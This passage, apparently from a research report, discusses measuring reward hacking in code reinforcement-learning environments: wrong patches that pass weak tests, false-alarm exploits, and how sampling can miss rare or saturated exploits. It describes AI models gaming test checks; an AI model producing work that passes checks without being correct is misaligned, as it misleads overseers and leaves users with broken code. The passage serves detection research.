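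The result depends heavily on the strength of the check. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found wrong patches that passed the tests on 22.4% of 49 software tasks, and a stronger attacker raised the figure to 57.8%. Some apparent exploits are false alarms. When one attacker could not see the known fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. A response that the check rejects may also be an honest mistake that the training grader missed, so an analyst should look for recurring patterns before calling it exploitation.

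Sampling can miss an exploit while it is still rare. If the exploit receives 0.1% of the positive advantage, a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. The measure also fails once every episode in a group contains a successful exploit, because such a group may have no positive advantage. Randomly sampling accepted responses from discarded groups would make these cases detectable.
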